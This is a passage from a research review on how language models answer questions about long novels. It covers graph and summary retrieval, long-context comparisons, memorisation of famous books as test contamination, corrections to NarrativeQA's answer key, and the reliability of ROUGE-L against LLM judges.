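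Two programs built the graphs, one for 20 of the novels and a newer one for the other ten. Both selected the sentences important to the plot and extracted people, things and relations from them, keeping a quotation as evidence for each relation. In the most successful route, the system ran a separate search for each answer option, combined rankings by keyword, meaning and position in the graph, and gave the reader up to six passages. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

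| What the reader received | All 30 novels | Older graphs (164 questions) | Newer graphs (70 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages from the best graph route | 53.85 | 54.3 | 52.9 |
| Passages from ordinary search | 51.71 | 52.4 | 50.0 |
| A compressed version of the book | 51.28 | 51.2 | 51.4 |
| The last 50,000 characters | 46.15 | 48.2 | 41.4 |
| No book | 40.17 | 37.2 | 47.1 |

The graph's lead over ordinary search is five questions out of 234, which could easily be due to chance. Three of the other graph conditions used the same evidence and differed only in the order of the answer options, and their highest and lowest scores were six questions apart.

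The lead over the last 50,000 characters is larger, at 18 questions, with a p-value of 0.0505 before correction. But Fu made 15 comparisons between graph routes and the other methods, and with that many, one is likely to look good by luck. The Holm correction accounts for this by multiplying the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons, which gives 15 × 0.0505, or about 0.76, so none of the graphs' advantages is statistically significant. Even the uncorrected result favors the graphs too much, because Fu chose the best route while inspecting results on these same novels. A follow-up with 340 questions and a hypothesis fixed in advance has not yet produced results.

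DetectiveQA marks the paragraphs that contain clues, and Fu checked how many of them were represented in the graphs that the two programs built. The older program captured something from 16% of these paragraphs, and the newer one from 73%. Fu concludes that the quality of the graph is the first bottleneck, since no search can follow a link to a clue that the graph doesn't contain.

That is true of a search that uses only the graph, but the accuracy figures don't show such a bottleneck. The best route was slightly more accurate on the novels with poor graphs, where it gained 17 points over answering without the book, compared with 6 points on the novels with good graphs. The books differ and 70 questions is a small sample, so this doesn't show that missing clues are harmless. More likely, the keyword and meaning searches found most of the evidence.

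For a model this small, working out what the clues imply seems to be as much of a problem as finding them. When Fu gave the model the marked clue paragraphs directly, with a prompt designed to stop it from favouring one answer letter, its accuracy was between 47% and 62%, depending on which letter was correct. These scores are close to what it achieved with passages from an imperfect search, although the prompt differed from the one in the main test.

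### When better searching gives worse answers

*Reading Between the Chapters*, from November 2026, more directly separates finding the relevant text from answering the question, and its system uses no graph. Each of its 1,853 questions comes with a list of the chapters needed to answer it, which typically span about half the book. One question about *Black Beauty* is which cough the narrator hears three times and what it comes to mean. It is the mare Ginger's cough, which he hears in a burning stable, after hard hunting, and years later at a London cab stand, where she is worn out.

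The system indexes passages, chapter summaries and five overviews of the whole book, including one of the characters and one of the chronology. The researchers redesigned it several times, testing each version on the same 80 questions about *Black Beauty*. The first version retrieved 34% of the required chapters, and a judge model rated 35% of its answers completely wrong. The second version searched separately for each part of a question and took no more than two passages from any chapter. It retrieved 52% of the required chapters, and the share of completely wrong answers fell to 22%.

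The third version found 69% of the chapters, but 40% of its answers were wrong. An extra step checked every passage against the question and rejected good evidence when the book's wording differed from the question's. The fourth version, which dropped the chapter summaries and most of the overviews, found 72% of the chapters. Its answers were wrong 30% of the time, particularly on questions about why the book puts one part before another. Restoring the summaries and overviews cut wrong answers to 21% and barely changed the share of chapters found.

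Passages alone were evidently not enough for some of these questions. The summaries gave the model an idea of how the parts of the book fit together, without a graph of events. The study did not test whether adding a graph would have helped, or compare this method with a model that reads the whole book.

### Comparisons with models that read the whole book

One existing comparison includes long-context models, although the models also differ in size. In *ClueWeaver*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. One reads the novel a stretch at a time and keeps the passages that seem to contain clues. The other answers from those passages, arranged in book order. The pair scored 55.8% on 104 multiple-choice DetectiveQA questions (a count inferred from the reported percentages). The same model without this training scored 36.5% when it read the novel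 directly.

That direct reader, like all the models run locally in the study, received only about the first 30,000 tokens of each book. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 nano, which could take in about 127,000 tokens, both scored 62.5%. They are small, inexpensive models from 2025, but they still did better than the specialised system. The gap is only seven questions, so it could be due to chance. Nobody tried selecting clues for Haiku, so we also don't know whether that would have helped it.

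Zhu and colleagues also found that selecting clues helped only after training. With an untrained clue-finder, the pair scored 49.0%, slightly less than the 50.0% it scored without one.

Many of the gains in this line of work come from small models or models that can take in only a little text at a time. In *Think Before you Write*, Papoudakis, Lapata and Keller (2026) likewise found that a model with 8 billion parameters and a limit of 32,000 tokens described characters more accurately when it first wrote out questions and answers about them. They tested character description rather than question answering.

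A map seems to help most when a model handles long inputs badly, whatever the model's size. In *Storyline Trees*, the top-down tree beat reading the book by 2.7 points on NovelQA with Qwen3-30B and by 8.5 points with the much larger Qwen3-235B. The larger model made better use of retrieved scenes, but it scored only 3 points higher than the smaller one when reading the whole book, which was sometimes truncated. Gemini 2.5 Pro handles long inputs well, and in *SagaScale* it did far better with the whole novel than with repeated searches, though those searches had no tree or graph to guide them.

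Keeping a record can also save money. The system in *Reading Between the Chapters* cost about $0.41 to index a book and less than a cent per answer. Based on figures from Zhu and colleagues, giving a long text to Claude Haiku 4.5 cost about 13 cents per question. But GPT-5 nano cost well under a cent, so a cheap long-context model may remove much of the saving.

To settle the question, researchers would have to give one of the strongest current models the same questions about the same recent novels in four ways: with the whole book, with repeated searches, with searches guided by a tree or graph, and with the whole book plus the tree or graph. None of these studies tested the last condition on a strong long-context model. A tree or graph might help even a model that has the full text, for instance by listing events in story order when the book narrates them in a different order. The test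 would also need enough causal and temporal questions to score them separately.

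## Memorised books, faulty answer keys and scoring rules

Such a test would need recent novels because language models can answer questions about many older ones from memory, which raises their scores. Errors in the answer key mostly lower those scores, as does grading answers by the words they share with the key. The reported gap between models and people may therefore be too small on one test and too large on another.

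### How much models remember of famous novels

*Speak, Memory* (2023) tests for memorised books by removing a character's name from a passage of 40 to 60 tokens that contains no other names. Someone who doesn't know the book has almost no chance of guessing the missing name. *OWL* (Srivastava, Korukluoglu and colleagues, 2025) used a looser version of this test on 20 well-known novels, and GPT-4o gave the right name 38.6% of the time. When asked instead for the title and author of the book a passage came from, it was right 92.3% of the time, although the passages averaged only 65 tokens. On books from 2024, the models in the study scored close to zero on both tasks.

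Recognising a book is easier than reciting it. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, gave 14 models 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that each would continue with exactly the next 50:

$$p=\prod_{t=51}^{100}P(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

They counted a passage as memorised if $p$ was at least 0.1%. This requires an average probability of about 87% per token, which is very unlikely for text the model has never seen. They repeated the calculation every ten characters through 200 books.

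The results varied widely from book to book. Even at a stricter threshold of 1%, the passages Llama 3.1 70B had memorised covered 90.9% of the first *Harry Potter* novel, but only 0.4% of Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*. For most of the 200 books, coverage was below 2% at the 0.1% threshold. *Memorization* (2025) found that the more ratings readers had given a book, the more of it researchers could extract from a Llama model. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reported that commercial models have also memorised long parts of copyrighted books.

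Low recitation scores don't rule out contamination, because a model can name the murderer in a novel without being able to recite the text. As Karpinska and colleagues point out, the training data probably also includes articles about well-known books and summaries of them. This is a particular problem for NarrativeQA, because its questions come from Wikipedia plot summaries that a model may have trained on.

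### Why new names don't hide an old book

Renaming a novel's characters may not disguise it from a pretrained model, which has many other clues to the book's identity. In 2017, Kočiský and colleagues replaced names with numbered markers and shuffled the numbers so that a program couldn't learn anything about a particular character. ∞Bench, another test of long texts, swaps the main names in its novels. When Karpinska and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo excerpts from these altered books, it recognised the originals and identified the changed names.

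The experiments by Srivastava and colleagues help explain why. Masking the character's name in an English passage cut the share of passages that models identified from 63.8% to 33.6% on average, so about half of the successes didn't depend on the name. Shuffling all the words in published translations lowered accuracy by only six or seven points. Models also recognised long passages more often than short ones. In English, the gap between passages of up to 50 tokens and those of over 100 was about 18 points, and a whole novel contains far more clues than either.

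Renaming can still make memory less useful. In *Beyond Math*, Jiang and Ferraro (2024) replaced names with ones from another culture, so that Sheldon became Jie Zhang. GPT-4o's accuracy at guessing who was speaking in television dialogue fell from 78.2% to 32.0%. It fell much less on questions about conversations in *Friends* (44.3% to 38.6%) and on judging the personalities of characters in novels (56.0% to 52.0%). The new names changed the accuracy of three graduate students by at most 2.2 points, so the renaming had not made the questions much harder for people.

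Jiang and Ferraro conclude that tasks about motives depend less on memory than tasks such as naming a speaker. If so, tests on famous books exaggerate how much harder "why" questions are than "who" questions, because memory helps more with "who". The evidence is mixed, though, since Llama 3.3 70B lost 16 points on the personality task. Unfamiliar names may also cause errors unrelated to memory. *WHODUNIT* (2025), a test on detective stories, includes versions that use the names of *Harry Potter* characters or Hollywood stars, which have their own associations.

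### What each remedy does to the questions

New books give the best protection against memorisation, but only until models train on them. Cooper and colleagues ran their test on four books from 2025, after Llama 3.1's training data ended, and found nothing memorised except copyright notices and popular quotations. Most of NoCha's novels date from 2023 and 2024, so a model released in late 2026 may have trained on them or on reviews of them. NoCha's books also reflect the tastes of the people who wrote the claims.

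Keeping a test private protects its questions, though a model may already know the novels. NovelQA withholds its answers, for example, but most of its books are classics. Keeping answers private also makes errors harder to find. Bonomo and colleagues were able to build LiteraryQA by cleaning up part of NarrativeQA only because NarrativeQA's answers are public.

*SagaScale* removed the questions that models could answer without the book, but this kind of filter removes questions whose answers are easy to guess as well as those whose answers the model remembers. It would remove a question about why someone ordered a pizza, because a model that has never seen the story could guess hunger. The causal questions that remain will tend to have unusual answers. GPT-4o did badly on unexpected causes even in short narratives, so a low causal score on a filtered test may partly reflect the filter.

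A no-book control keeps all the questions and measures how many a model can answer without reading. Suppose a model answers a share $m$ correctly without the book and a share $s$ with it. If reading never spoils an answer it already had, the book lets it answer this share of the questions it would otherwise have missed:

$$\frac{s-m}{1-m}$$

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 10.4% on *SagaScale* without the text and 79.6% with it, which is 77% of the possible improvement. The small Qwen model that answered multiple-choice questions about detective novels rose from 40% to 54%, only 23% of the possible improvement. Reading explains most of Gemini's score, but memory and guessing could account for about three-quarters of Qwen's.

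However, the control can underestimate how much a model has memorised. Cooper and colleagues found that Llama models could recite more of a book when given a longer passage from it. A full novel may likewise help a model recall a plot summary that it would not recall from the title alone. New books avoid this problem until models are trained on them.

### What was wrong with NarrativeQA's texts and answers

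LiteraryQA has about a third as many question-answer pairs as NarrativeQA's test set, mostly because Bonomo and colleagues wanted a consistent set of prose narratives and dropped film scripts, plays and non-narrative works. Most of the pairs they left out were not faulty.

| Step | Stories left | Question-answer pairs left |
|---|---|---|
| NarrativeQA test set | 355 | 10,557 |
| Without film scripts | 177 | 5,350 |
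| Without plays and non-narrative works | 146 | 4,543 |
| Without books paired with the wrong summary | 138 | 4,223 |
| Without duplicates and doubtful corrections | 138 | 3,785 |

The eight mismatched books are the most serious fault. Their 320 questions came from summaries of different texts, so even careful reading of the books would not help answer them. The remaining texts contained web formatting and Project Gutenberg headers and licences, which together averaged about 3,000 tokens per book.

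Bonomo and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku compare each question-answer pair with the plot summary and correct any problems. It changed 1,608 of the 4,223 pairs, or 38%. Some of the originals were plainly wrong. One question asked why a new ship was brought in from Liverpool, but the summary mentions a new crew. Another asked how Zuleika chose to travel away from Oxford, and one of its reference answers was "All of the undergraduate students."

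The true error rate is probably well below 38%, because many of the changes only reworded acceptable text. Two of the researchers checked the changes in a sample of 20 books. They judged about 95% of the corrected pairs to be sound when Haiku had changed only the question or only the answers, but 65% when it had changed both. They therefore removed all 308 pairs in which both had changed. A corrected pair can still be wrong about the novel, since Haiku checked it only against the summary.

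Faulty keys are not unique to NarrativeQA. *L-Eval* also had to correct or delete questions from QuALITY, the multiple-choice test on shorter stories.

The next table shows how the cleaning changed the ROUGE-L scores of two models that read the whole books.

| Questions | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|
| NarrativeQA, all 177 books | 20.8 | 22.0 |
| NarrativeQA, the 138 books kept | 21.7 | 22.9 |
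| LiteraryQA | 25.3 | 23.0 |

Removing unsuitable books raised Haiku's and Gemini's scores by about a point each. The later steps, mainly the corrections, raised Haiku's score by 3.6 points and Gemini's by 0.1. Bonomo and colleagues take the higher scores as a sign of cleaner data, but Haiku wrote the corrections, so its answers probably resemble their wording. The share of Haiku's answers that exactly matched a reference answer rose from 1.2% to 4.3%, while Gemini's fell from 2.5% to 1.6%.

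For example, one harmless change involved the question of who Philip was sent to live with after his mother died. The original references, "His aunt and uncle" and "Aunt and uncle", were both correct, but Haiku expanded the second to "Philip was sent to live with his aunt Louisa and uncle William Carey". This raises the ROUGE-L score of the answer "Philip was sent to live with his aunt and uncle" from 57 to 87.

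### Word overlap and human judgement

Haiku also scored lower on NarrativeQA's books (20.8) than the 2021 BART system did on the full test set (29.2). Haiku lost points for style because, unlike BART, it had not been trained to imitate NarrativeQA's short answers.

To see which scores could be trusted, two of the researchers graded answers from seven models on a scale from 1 to 5. They then used Kendall's τ to compare the human ranking of the models with the ranking from each automatic score. Seven models form 21 pairs. If the two rankings agree on the order of $C$ pairs and disagree on $D$, then

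$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{21}$$

when there are no ties. A value of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means that agreements and disagreements balance out. The table includes METEOR, which counts matching words but also accepts synonyms and different forms of the same word. It also includes three language-model judges, first with only the reference answers and then with the book's summary as well.

| Scoring method | τ, NarrativeQA | τ, LiteraryQA | 95% interval, LiteraryQA |
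|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.03 | 0.06 | −0.24 to 0.39 |
| METEOR | 0.15 | 0.44 | 0.14 to 0.81 |
| Prometheus 2 7B, references only | 0.22 | 0.45 | −0.05 to 0.88 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, references only | 0.31 | 0.37 | −0.14 to 0.81 |
| GPT-4.1, references only | 0.35 | 0.33 | −0.14 to 0.71 |
| Prometheus 2 7B, with summary | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.33 to 0.98 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with summary | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.09 to 0.90 |
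| GPT-4.1, with summary | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.20 to 0.90 |

ROUGE-L was almost useless for ranking these models. NExtLong-8B had the highest ROUGE-L score on LiteraryQA and the lowest grade from Prometheus, a small model trained to mark answers. Haiku had the second-lowest ROUGE-L score and the highest grade.

Judges did best when they had the summary, probably because they could then accept a correct answer that neither reference contained. Without it, they were not clearly better than METEOR. The intervals are wide because there were only seven models, and swapping a single pair changes τ by about 0.1. GPT-4.1's correlation with people fell slightly on the cleaned data when it had only the references, contrary to Bonomo and colleagues' claim that agreement improved for every judge in that setting.

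Many newer studies use judges. Tian and colleagues, for example, queried theirs five times per answer and found its verdicts highly consistent. This rules out much random error, but a judge can still repeat the same mistake every time. ROUGE-L is also still used on NarrativeQA, for example in *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026).

### The low scores on causal and nested questions

These correlations can't show how much ROUGE-L lowered the 2021 scores on causal and nested questions, whose answers tend to be longer and more varied in wording than answers that are names.

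The human scores on FairytaleQA allow a rough estimate of how much the scoring contributes to the gap between question types. People scored 86.4 on questions about characters and 58.9 on causal ones, or 68% as much. In 2021, the BART reader scored 40.5 on questions about relations between concepts, which are often answered with a name. If its causal score had fallen in the same proportion, it would have been 27.6. It was actually 22.9, so the scoring could explain about 13 of the 17.6 points between the two types. The other 4.7 points are about 1.4 times their standard error, using the earlier guess about how much individual scores vary, and could be due to chance. If we instead assume that the scoring lowers causal scores by the same number of points for the reader as for people, 27.5, it could explain the entire difference.

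The two datasets differ in their stories and the length of their answers, so neither calculation is precise. Causal questions may still have been harder for BART, but its ROUGE-L scores are weak evidence that they were. Even this rough correction is impossible for nested questions, because nobody has published a separate human score for them.

Regrading the old answers with a judge would help only if researchers first checked that it was equally strict with each type of question. A judge that ranks models correctly overall could still be too generous with plausible reasons and too strict with names.

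### Which results could change

Better scoring could change the 2021 ranking of question types and any ranking of recent models by ROUGE-L. The size of the progress since 2021 is also uncertain, because the scores measure different things. The best 2021 system scored 29.2 on NarrativeQA, which measures shared words, while the best result on LiteraryQA in *Storyline Trees* was 69.2%, which is the share of answers that a judge accepted. High scores on multiple-choice questions about well-known novels are also doubtful, because models can answer many of the questions from memory or by guessing.

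Comparisons between two methods are more reliable when the model, questions and scoring stay the same. If 5% of the reference answers are wrong and neither method matches them, a true difference of 10 points shows up as 9.5. Such errors can't explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 19 points higher with the whole novel than with repeated searches, or why models did worse on the same question when researchers added irrelevant text.

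Memorised books, faulty answer keys and scoring rules don't explain the large gap between people and the models of 2024 on NoCha either. Models only had to answer true or false, so the wording of their answers didn't affect their scores, and new readers agreed with nearly all the labels they checked. Any memory the models had of the books would most likely have made the gap look smaller.

These faults also do not explain GPT-4o's trouble with short narratives that told effects before causes, because the stories were newly generated and the questions asked only whether one event caused another. In the 2026 test of event order, malformed rows lowered the overall scores, but when scored only on the pairs it had answered, DeepSeek still did worse on flashbacks with a misleading event list.
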